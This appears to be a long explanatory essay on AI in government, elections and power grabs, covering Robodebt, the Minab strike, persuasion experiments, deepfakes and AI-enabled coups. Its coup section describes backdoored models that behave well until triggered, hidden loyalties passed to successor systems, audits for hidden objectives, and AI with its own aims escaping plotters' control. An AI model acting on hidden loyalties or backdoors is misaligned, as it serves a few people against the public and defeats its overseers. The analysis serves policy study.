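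The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

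According to the commission, government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings in a higher court or stop the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people with the same kind of debt didn't hear about them. The scheme lasted until the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019.

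The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The public service commissioner found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct.

These cases are good evidence that automation lets a bad rule harm people much faster than appeals can help them, and that officials may keep defending a system after they have reason to think it is unlawful. They are poor evidence about what AGI would do. A more capable system might have warned that averaging was illegal. On the other hand, Carney could see the error because the method was a single division, and a tribunal would find it far harder to spot an unlawful assumption in a model with billions of parameters. In both countries, journalists, courts and parliament forced the government to stop, but only after years.

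### The strike on Minab

Public inquiries established who had made the main decisions in those two scandals. Nobody has yet publicly established who made the main decisions behind the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children.

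That headline overstates the evidence. It refers to a Bloomberg investigation from September, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed several contributing causes: faulty intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on Maven, an AI targeting system from the software company Palantir. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French account of the same investigation, adds that some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. According to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026), Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

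Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..."). If that is right, Anthropic could not find out whether its product had contributed to the deaths of more than a hundred children.

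The military began investigating the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members who took part. However, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the investigation's results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek ("How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI").

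In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026) that the strike in Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. It might also have happened without AI, since people working from old images make the same kind of mistake. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after CIA officers using outdated maps identified the wrong building. Within a year, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The public can't yet tell how much of the fault for the Minab strike lies with the commanders who approved the target, the officials who cut the staff, the analysts or the software. Secrecy is at least as much a reason for that as AI is.

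### Does AI destroy institutions?

The problems so far have come from particular systems that people designed or used badly. Hartzog and Silbey make a broader claim, that AI degrades institutions even when people use it as intended. Their argument rests on what designers call affordances, the uses that an object's features encourage, as a mug's shape is suited to lifting and drinking. They think AI encourages people to hand over their thinking and does three kinds of damage.

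AI erodes expertise. Staff get less practice and pass on less knowledge to their successors when the system is right, and have to spend time finding and fixing its mistakes when it is wrong. AI also short-circuits decisions by hiding rules that people would otherwise notice and argue about. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 in back taxes and can say only that its AI system is reliable. They recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report an apparent American missile attack because he correctly suspected a false alarm. A machine in his place would have had no career to risk and no reason to defy procedure. Finally, AI isolates people. Staff who consult a chatbot instead of a colleague get less practice at handling disagreement and develop less of the shared purpose that holds an institution together.

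Hartzog and Silbey's evidence is weaker than their conclusion that AI is a "death sentence for civic institutions". They cite a study in which about half of workers who received sloppy AI-generated work from a colleague saw that colleague as less capable, and 42% as less trustworthy. That is a plausible sign of strain in offices, but it doesn't measure the decline of any court or university. They also point to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which used AI as it dismantled parts of the federal government. DOGE's leaders wanted to cut those agencies anyway, so it is hard to tell how much harm AI added. Their claim that AI rarely produces original ideas is outdated, since AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics during 2026.

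In the abstract of his reply, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, objects that his opponents seem to compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as these ought to work. Many people who need a lawyer can't afford one, so their alternative to imperfect AI advice is no advice. Perlman disclosed that Claude helped draft his reply, but this doesn't affect the argument.

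The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, finds Perlman's question fair but partly beside the point. He reads Hartzog and Silbey as arguing for precaution, on the grounds that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the wrong method when the damage could be catastrophic and irreversible. His own doubt is about cause and effect, because trust in institutions and respect for their rules were falling before chatbots existed. AI may be speeding up a decline that it did not start.

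Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper but thinks its claim applies to today's generative AI rather than every possible kind. In the podcast conversation *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the gap between the paper's sweeping diagnosis and its modest remedies, as well as the case for tools built for one institution's needs. If such tools can work, "death sentence" is too strong, because the outcome depends on choices about design and use.

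### When AI has made public services better

Togo is a good test case for Perlman's question. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government wanted to send cash to its poorest citizens but had no reliable register of who they were. Researchers trained a model to estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile-phone records. Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that the model wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than choosing recipients by region, the government's other realistic option. It would have wrongly excluded 9–35% more than selection from a full register of households, which Togo did not have. Whether such a system is an improvement therefore depends on what the government could have done instead.

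AI can also help find corruption. The economists Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a model on the budgets of Brazilian municipalities that auditors had already checked for corruption. In their simulations, audits aimed at the places the model rated most suspicious found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits. In a live programme, mayors who knew what the model flagged might learn to disguise their accounts.

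A field trial in an Indian state shows why an accurate model isn't enough. Barwahwala and colleagues (2024) built a model to find firms that existed only to evade tax, and inspectors who visited the addresses found that it was usually right. Yet the inspections didn't significantly increase cancelled registrations or recovered tax. Bullock and colleagues note that the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the model's flags.

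Automation can also lead a state to scrutinize the wrong people. Bullock and colleagues describe how America's tax service automated its audits of a tax credit for low earners because their returns were simple enough for the software to handle. Low earners therefore faced a high rate of audits, and Black single mothers faced a disproportionate share of them. Bullock and colleagues hope that more capable AI could make auditing fairer by handling the complicated returns of the rich, but someone would still have to decide to use it for that.

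The helpful systems replaced something worse, and people could check their output against the facts by visiting an address or auditing a town hall. The consequences of a flag also matter. In Brazil, a flag would send an auditor to examine a public body's books, so a false alarm would waste some of the auditor's time. In the Netherlands, a flag could begin a process that ended with a family owing tens of thousands of euros.

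### A state too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues ask what would change if governments had AGI, which they define as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Their argument is theoretical, and they cite little evidence except from today's narrower systems. They expect AGI to change government through three channels.

Governments now use AI mainly to sort information and advise officials on individual decisions. AGI could exercise judgement itself, as an "artificial bureaucrat". If it were better and cheaper than officials, good administration would seem to require using it.

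In a traditional benefits office, staff meet claimants and use their discretion. In what scholars call a system-level bureaucracy, the important choices are built into the software, and few officials handle cases. AGI could extend this model to work that still needs judgement, which would move power from thousands of officials to whoever controls the system. It would also remove people who might refuse an unlawful order.

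The last channel is democratic input. Each citizen might have a "digital twin", a model of their preferences that answers consultations or even votes on their behalf. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin that was right 99% of the time could be a reasonable proxy, but this depends on the errors being random. In a referendum that would have split 50.5% to 49.5%, twins that misrepresented 1% of voters as supporting the losing side would reverse the result.

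These changes could push a country in either of two directions. Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, which holds that liberty survives only while the state and society are roughly matched in strength. A state with AGI could become a "despotic Leviathan" that watches everyone and punishes every minor offence. Bullock and colleagues give a small example from 2022, when American regulators had Tesla recall software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Police mostly overlook this when people do it, but software makes every instance visible.

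If AGI spread faster among citizens, companies and criminals than within government, the state might instead become an "absent Leviathan", too weak to keep order or collect tax. Billions of AI agents could create more transactions than regulators could follow, and some would hide money in structures too complex for any inspector to untangle.

A country could suffer both at once if its government tracked every payment to benefit claimants but could no longer trace the fortunes held by people whose AI is better than the tax office's. The American audits are a mild, low-tech example of this.

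Bullock and colleagues are perhaps too hopeful that AGI will improve responsiveness by adapting to new situations at least as well as people do. A system can adapt well to the wishes of the minister who controls it and still ignore claimants. They are more cautious about accountability. An organisation can answer for its AI much as it answers for its staff, but nobody can punish an AI as they would a person, so the fear of punishment can't deter it.

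### Can officials check the systems they rely on?

If an AI can't be deterred, officials need to know in advance how it will behave. Even specialists find this hard to predict. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, published two reviews of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. The earlier one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the company's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. The review relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

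Jurkovic and colleagues thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable of such damage, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. For the other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR reached this more worrying finding with much better access than Jurkovic and colleagues had, and few government departments could expect such access from a supplier.

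A benefits agency can look for a model's ordinary mistakes without first ruling out hidden aims, which is harder. It can give the model a few thousand claims that experienced officials have already decided, compare the answers, and look for groups that fare worse. If the Australian government had tested Robodebt on people with irregular earnings, the false debts would have been obvious. But the test works only if officials can work out the right answers themselves. If the agency stops training them, or gives AGI questions that no person can answer, it will have nothing to compare the results with.

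## Can AI persuasion and fabrication weaken elections and public trust?

When agencies and tribunals fail to correct a government's mistakes, voters can still punish it at the next election, as long as they can find out what it did and make up their own minds. AI might interfere with this in three ways. Chatbots can persuade people to change their views. Large numbers of fake accounts can make an opinion look more popular than it is. And because convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

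### How well do chatbots persuade?

The largest experiments are reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). They recruited 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the chatbots moved people 9.4 points further than the control group, or 15.2 points if they had disagreed at the start. A 9.4-point shift doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides, since someone who moves from 30 to 40 still disagrees.

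A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in two American studies that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two teams' findings on personal data are closer. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to the reader, and in the British experiments tailoring added less than one point.

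The most persuasive tactic was to supply a lot of facts. Models told to do this moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. But models were less accurate when they supplied more facts. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to provide information, and 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining every persuasive technique would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had started out opposed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% for all the chatbots.

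Lying doesn't seem to make the chatbots more persuasive, because a model told to invent facts did no better than one that wasn't. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist David Rand, who worked on the experiments, explained the false claims by saying that a chatbot that has to produce a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones.

Rand also worked on Lin and colleagues' study of real election campaigns, which *Nature* published at the same time. About two months before the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020.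 The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards him.

The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles about 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed. One plausible reason is that few Americans were still undecided about Trump. Rand said in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* that about one in 25 Americans, and one in ten Canadians and Poles, reported changing how they intended to vote. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

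More recent models can out-persuade professionals. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and could win cash prizes. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to replies as short and slow as theirs, which suggests that it won by providing more information rather than by having special insight into people. Whether people thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

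These effects fade. In the first British experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained in the American election study. Five to ten months after the contest with debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

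### Why a laboratory effect may not appear in an election

The volunteers in these experiments were paid to have a political conversation that many people would avoid. In the *Nature* study, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) points out. A real campaign has to find voters who oppose it, get them to talk, and compete with everything else they hear.

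As a rough calculation, suppose a state has a million voters and a campaign gets 20,000 of the other candidate's supporters to talk to its chatbot. If one in 25 switches sides, the campaign gains 800 voters, and if a third of those stay switched until election day, it keeps about 270. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the total change is about 530 votes, or 0.05% of the electorate. At the Canadian and Polish rate of one in ten, it would be about 0.13%. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so even a small shift can occasionally decide an election. But the other side can use chatbots too, and the two effects may largely cancel out.

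The calculation assumes one conversation per person. An assistant that people used every day could try many times, without anyone having to agree to a political debate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this with 3,160 people. Some received a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret persuasion had very little effect. This is better evidence about everyday life than any of the shorter experiments, though it covers a single policy. The effect may have been small because people rarely raised the subject, rather than because they resisted the chatbot's arguments. The subject would come up more often during an election campaign.

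People may also discount a chatbot they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

### Faking public agreement

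Fake accounts can influence people just by seeming numerous, whereas a chatbot has to persuade them with arguments. Suppose 100 residents comment online about a new bus lane, 70 in favour and 30 against. If an opponent uses fake accounts to post 60 more comments against it, 56% of the comments oppose the lane. Some real supporters may change their minds because they think their neighbours disagree, and the council may drop the plan.

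Faking public opinion does not require advanced AI. In 2017 America's communications regulator invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced millions of fake comments supporting the repeal, and one college student submitted more than seven million opposing it.

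AI could make such operations harder to spot. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, work towards a common goal and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. Older bots were often easy to detect because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could give each account its own history, slang and posting habits, join a gardening group or a veterans' forum, and introduce politics months later. It could also flood a journalist or candidate with abuse that appeared to come from thousands of unconnected people, until the target left public life.

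The paper, published in *Science* in 2026, is a forecast rather than an experiment, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms and governments behave. They cite Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of its content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue, however, that relying on human staff limited how much the operation could produce and how fast it could adapt, and that it also aimed to spread distrust, which is harder to measure.

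The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network may already be trying to influence AI models through their training data. It publishes the same articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that programs collecting training data will pick them up. Models trained on these articles could then repeat the network's stories to people who would never visit the sites.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warns about "synthetic consensus", its name for AI-generated content that imitates broad public agreement. The two sources are not fully independent, since Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, co-wrote the *Science* paper.

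### When real evidence becomes deniable

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the way deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made recordings of things that never happened, could help people deny real recordings of what they did. If voters know that voices are easy to clone, a minister recorded asking for a bribe can claim that someone cloned her voice.

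Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can keep support by falsely calling a scandal fake. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 Americans learned of a scandal involving a politician, who then called the story fake, apologised or did not respond. The false claim could work by making people unsure what had happened, or by rallying supporters against a hostile press. Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, reports that it preserved more support than an apology or silence did, and that it worked on voters from different parties. It was less successful against video evidence, and *Cry fake news and gain support* adds that fact-checking could eliminate the benefit.

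The weaker result for video may not last, because Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments before the public could make convincing video from a written description. If people trusted video because it was hard to fake, the protection may shrink as they learn that this has changed.

Politicians have dismissed real recordings as AI-made. In September 2025, Trump said that a video of someone throwing things out of a White House window was AI-made, after his team had indicated that it was real, according to an Associated Press report cited in *CivicBench* (2026). In Sudan in 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a recording that investigators found to be authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined the public's response and found that only 1.9% believed him, and many people pointed to his bad reputation. The excuse doesn't work for every politician,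 though people did express more uncertainty about this recording than about an actual deepfake.

Claiming that evidence is fake can help a defendant even if the judges reject the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who is shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says the audio is a clone. If prosecutors must then spend months proving where each file came from, he gains time, and victims who have only a phone recording may not be able to prove its origin.

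### The New Hampshire robocalls

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. He said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

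Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. Some people may have stayed at home because of the call, but nobody has shown how many. Federal regulators fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The fake was cheap to make, but voters reported it quickly and investigators traced it within weeks. A fake spread through private messages would be harder to trace.

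### Romania's annulled election

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Declassified intelligence reports had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu that used paid influencers and thousands of accounts, and hinted at Russian involvement. The court also objected to undeclared campaign funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI.

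People still disagree about what caused Georgescu's success. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, test accounts reportedly saw content supporting one candidate several times more often than content supporting a rival, but the platform disputed this. Romanian journalists reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party denied that it had meant to help him. Many Romanians were also angry with the established parties. The public documents did not estimate how many votes the online campaign had changed. They mostly described influencers and coordinated accounts, so Romania is weak evidence about AI in particular.

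In January 2025, after the annulment, the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul an election on the basis of classified intelligence alone. If a court can cancel a vote based on evidence of manipulation that the public can't examine, a less scrupulous court could do the same to keep a government in power. Schroeder and colleagues also fear that growing doubts about elections could make people accept postponing them or rejecting the results. Officials barred Georgescu from the May 2025 repeat election, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won.

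### AI ads in the 2026 American midterms

American campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale in the November 2026 midterms. By early October, Franz and Ridout had tracked $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated ads (*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, 2026). In mid-October, Political Wire put the spending at $137 million and quoted The New York Times as reporting that Republican campaigns and allied groups had produced more than 80% of the ads (*$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms*, 2026).

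According to Political Wire, some ads were fairly ordinary attacks that placed an opponent beside an unpopular figure in the same party, such as Hillary Clinton. Others invented events. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes a realistic video of a Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Death to America". No federal law regulated the practice and state laws varied, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026). As a result, many ads did not disclose their use of AI, according to Franz and Ridout.

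In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports that the ads did not sway voters. James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas, and Republicans lost heavily elsewhere. These results make a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one, because Talarico might have won by more without the ads. Earlier research would predict a small effect. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising in general at less than one percentage point of the vote, and that estimate should apply to AI-made ads too, since they can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

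### What fakes do to trust

In 2020, the political scientists Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an experiment in which they showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known fake video of Barack Obama. The video left more people unsure than deceived, and those who were unsure had less trust in news on social media. That link is only a correlation, because the researchers could not control who became unsure.

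Less trust in social media could be healthy, but it does harm when people become equally suspicious of reliable sources. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 political videos are fake, and warnings about deepfakes lead people to reject half of the fakes along with 5% of the real videos. They avoid 5 fakes but wrongly dismiss about 50 real videos, some of which may show a politician's misconduct. When fakes are rare, indiscriminate suspicion can lead voters to reject more true information than false.

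Nobody has yet shown that AI has reduced trust across a whole country, and a further fall would not prove it, since trust was already declining before chatbots. Some of the effects might be good. Schroeder and colleagues think that people who doubt what they see online may return to professional journalists. That would help the press if it can survive, but Hartzog and Silbey doubt it can.

### Is the danger overstated?

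Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that misinformation had never been limited by a shortage of false stories. Most people read little of it, and those who seek it out already have plenty. More convincing fakes also add little, because a crude edit or a real photograph with a false caption will convince someone who wants to believe it.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide in 2024 and found that half had no deceptive purpose. Most of the deceptive content could have been made cheaply without AI. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that deepfake posts usually attracted fewer views than other posts, and that most accounts sharing many deepfakes had modest followings.

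The sceptics are probably right about the elections so far, but their argument is based largely on fakes that people scroll past. It applies less well to chatbots, which were more persuasive than static messages in the largest experiments. Vote counts also don't measure the harm to a candidate who withdraws after months of abuse, or to a victim whose genuine recording nobody believes.

It is also unclear how far the evidence applies to AGI. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a model with ten times the computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, greater intelligence alone would not let AI persuade people of anything it liked, nor would it give people more time for politics. AGI would also give everyone cheap access to able advocates, so a small charity could argue its case as well as an oil company. Waldron notes that chatbots have already persuaded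 some people to give up conspiracy theories.

The larger risk may come from whoever supplies the AI. Two rival campaigns with equally good chatbots might cancel each other out, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company behind both could still favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Governments may also be able to bias models in their own favour. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study of 37 countries in which AI models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, perhaps because the models had learned from what those media published. If most people came to rely on one company's AGI for news and advice, a slight bias could reach nearly all of them. Each voter would see only their own conversations, so noticing the pattern would require access to the system or a comparison of many conversations.

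## Could a small group use AGI to take or keep power?

A group that controlled AGI might ignore elections and take power by force, or use its position in government to make sure it never lost an election. People have tried both many times without AI, and they have often failed because the soldiers and officials they depended on refused to cooperate.

### The people a coup needs

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs officers to pass on his orders, soldiers to occupy buildings, and officials to keep the country running afterwards. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs many of the same people. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them failed.

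In 1920, Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with rebel troops, but workers went on strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and he gave up after four days. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but legislators still got in and voted against the decree within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited the decree's quick defeat to soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out their orders.

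Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%, partly, they argue, because soldiers and officials are more willing to change sides when they aren't under attack. But soldiers also desert governments that already look doomed, so it is hard to tell how much defections contribute to success. A few refusals also may not be enough. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government imprisoned him and sent the army in anyway.

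A plot that involves many people is also hard to keep secret. Suppose a coup needs 200 people, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it beforehand. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. With five people, the chance is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Real conspirators watch one another and try to end up on the winning side, so their decisions are not independent, but a smaller plot is still much easier to hide.

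### How AGI could replace them

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Nobody has tried this, so the argument is theoretical. It rests on three risk factors.

The simplest way to take or keep power with AGI is for a head of government to replace officers, analysts and police with AI systems that obey only him. He might do this openly, and each replacement could look like ordinary modernisation. By the time he gave an unlawful order, few people would be left who could refuse it.

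AI could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a system to behave as promised while secretly serving them. If a government installed the system throughout its army, the people who trained it could control forces they did not officially command. If the system helped build its successors, it might pass this loyalty on to them.

Some evidence from current models suggests that a hidden loyalty would be hard to find or remove. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams found a hidden objective that Anthropic researchers had trained into a model. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data. A government that buys AI as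 an online service may have no better access than that team did.

The last risk factor is exclusive access. If a few people controlled a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons research, they could use it to gain power before anyone caught up, even if they did not command an army at the start. This danger would be greatest if AI began to speed up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become very large.

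Replacing soldiers is harder than replacing officials, because a government would need large numbers of capable robots or drones, as well as AGI, to occupy a city without human troops. AGI could replace intelligence analysts, censors and tax officials much sooner. A ruler might therefore stop depending on the civil service years before being able to do without the army, and soldiers would remain an important check in the meantime.

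AI systems could also refuse to help with a coup. If developers trained a model to reject such orders, and nobody could secretly retrain it, every copy would refuse, which no army can guarantee of its soldiers. But the same uniformity could help the plotters, because if one copy were loyal to them, thousands of others would be too.

A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* noted that plotters who rely on AI to seize power must also trust it to hand that power over. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters might have no human supporters left to help control it. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones could lose control of the country to the AI, which would be worse for everyone.

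### Keeping power through surveillance

A leader already in office may not need a coup. If he can identify opponents before they organise, he can stay for decades while courts and elections continue in name. Identifying them used to take a lot of staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 residents, and even more unpaid or part-time informers. AI that can recognise faces, read messages and listen to calls could do most of that work.

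Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested in *AI-tocracy* whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities prevent unrest. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases of facial recognition. Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

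Police buy facial recognition systems where they expect trouble, so comparing areas with and without them would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which police cannot control. Certain kinds of weather make unrest more likely on days when people elsewhere in China are already protesting. The effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller where police had previously bought one standard deviation more facial recognition. It was about half as large where they had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no clear difference.

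When other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, bought facial recognition, it did not have this effect. This suggests that police use of the technology mattered, rather than some general difference between modern and old-fashioned local governments. However, the main estimate is fairly imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the test it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. News reports also miss some protests, although Beraja and colleagues argue that censorship is unlikely to explain the result.

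The study found that a year after police departments bought the technology, they were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. It did not measure whether this made the police more obedient, but the change left fewer officers on the street who could choose not to act.

Repression also helped the companies. Two years after winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and was three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. These countries' institutions tended to weaken around the time of the purchases, but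 this correlation doesn't show that the technology was the cause, because a government planning a crackdown may buy cameras as part of it.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions despite surveillance cameras, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. Police reportedly used phone data and facial recognition to trace some of the protesters afterwards. Such surveillance may have made people more reluctant to join later protests.

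### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Democracies can buy such tools too, and a dispute in the United States has raised the question of who should limit their use. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

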